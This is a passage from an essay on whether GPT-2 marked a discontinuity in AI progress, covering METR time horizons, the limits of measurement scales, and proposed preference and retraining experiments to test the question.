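METR's scale would be difficult to extend to models from before 2019. If the horizon had also doubled every 207 days before then, GPT-1 would have had a horizon of about one second, and the best model of June 2017 about a third of a second. METR's shortest tasks take a person one second, including the time to read the question, and it is hard to imagine a useful task that takes much less.

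The index needs models scored on overlapping sets of tests, and published results from those years hardly overlap. OpenAI changed its testing method, which left few comparable scores for GPT-1 and GPT-2, and the recurrent networks before them share few tests with GPT-2 other than perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues also left out any model with scores on three or fewer tests, which would exclude many models from that period.

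Kwa and colleagues found that the trend among models from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. This suggests that GPT-2 fits well with later models. But it would fit equally well if it had been five years ahead of every earlier model and its successors had progressed from there.

The scales also don't measure text quality. GPT-2 drew attention because it could write a passable page in seconds, when a person might take half an hour. But its 2-second horizon comes from questions such as which file is likely to contain a password.

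Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can call a model a big leap without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat, and that AI has no such scale. METR's figures illustrate this. The time horizon rose by 6.5 seconds from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by 71 minutes from o1 to o3. The later step was more than 600 times larger in minutes but smaller in doublings, at 1.5 against 1.9. Measuring progress in years still requires a choice of scale.

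### A test with the surviving models

Researchers could still make the missing comparison with models that people can run today. A reasonable selection would be one recurrent network each from 2016 and 2017, the Fusion Model, GPT-1 and the four sizes of GPT-2. A 2019 study by See and colleagues compared two of these eight models, without human readers.

All eight models would continue the same prompts, on subjects from news to fiction, and researchers would keep every output. They would use the same decoding rule for every model but try several settings, because one that suits GPT-2 might make an older model repeat itself. They would also have to remove incidental clues to which model wrote a text, such as GPT-1's lack of capital letters. Readers would then choose the better of two continuations of the same prompt, without knowing where they came from. Running the test at 50, 200 and 500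 words would show whether GPT-2's advantage grew with length.

The experiment need not be very large. With 400 independent comparisons between two models, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Eight models make 28 pairs, so each text length would need 11,200 comparisons. All three lengths would need 33,600, which is fewer than Zhang and colleagues used in their study of decoding.

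Researchers could turn the preferences into ratings with the Elo formula used for Go programs and then calculate a discontinuity in the usual way. Suppose, in an invented example, that the best model's rating rose by 60 points a year from 2016 to GPT-1, and that GPT-2 was 180 points above GPT-1. Readers would prefer GPT-2's text to GPT-1's about 74% of the time. The gain would equal three years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took eight months, so GPT-2 would be about 2.3 years early.

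### Retraining the old designs

Comparing surviving models can't show whether researchers could have built better ones at the time. Retraining older designs could help to answer that. Someone could train a recurrent network of 2017 design and a transformer of GPT-1's design on the same varied web text, each with GPT-2's training compute. If the recurrent network then wrote nearly as well as GPT-2, researchers could have built a comparable model two years earlier, but nobody had paid for it. If only the transformer did, the necessary technique dates from 2017, and the delay until 2019 was mostly due to money and data.

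Such experiments have become much quicker to run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. If training the full GPT-2 took $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, as estimated earlier, eight modern processors each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need a little over four days, and a recurrent network would take longer.

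We can learn little about 2019 from the speedrun, since its participants use every method they can find, including recent ones. An experiment about the past would have to forbid anything invented after a chosen date. Even then, it would somewhat overstate how well the older designs would have done at the time, because researchers today know roughly which settings work and that a larger model is worth the expense. In 2017 they would have had to learn both by trial and error.
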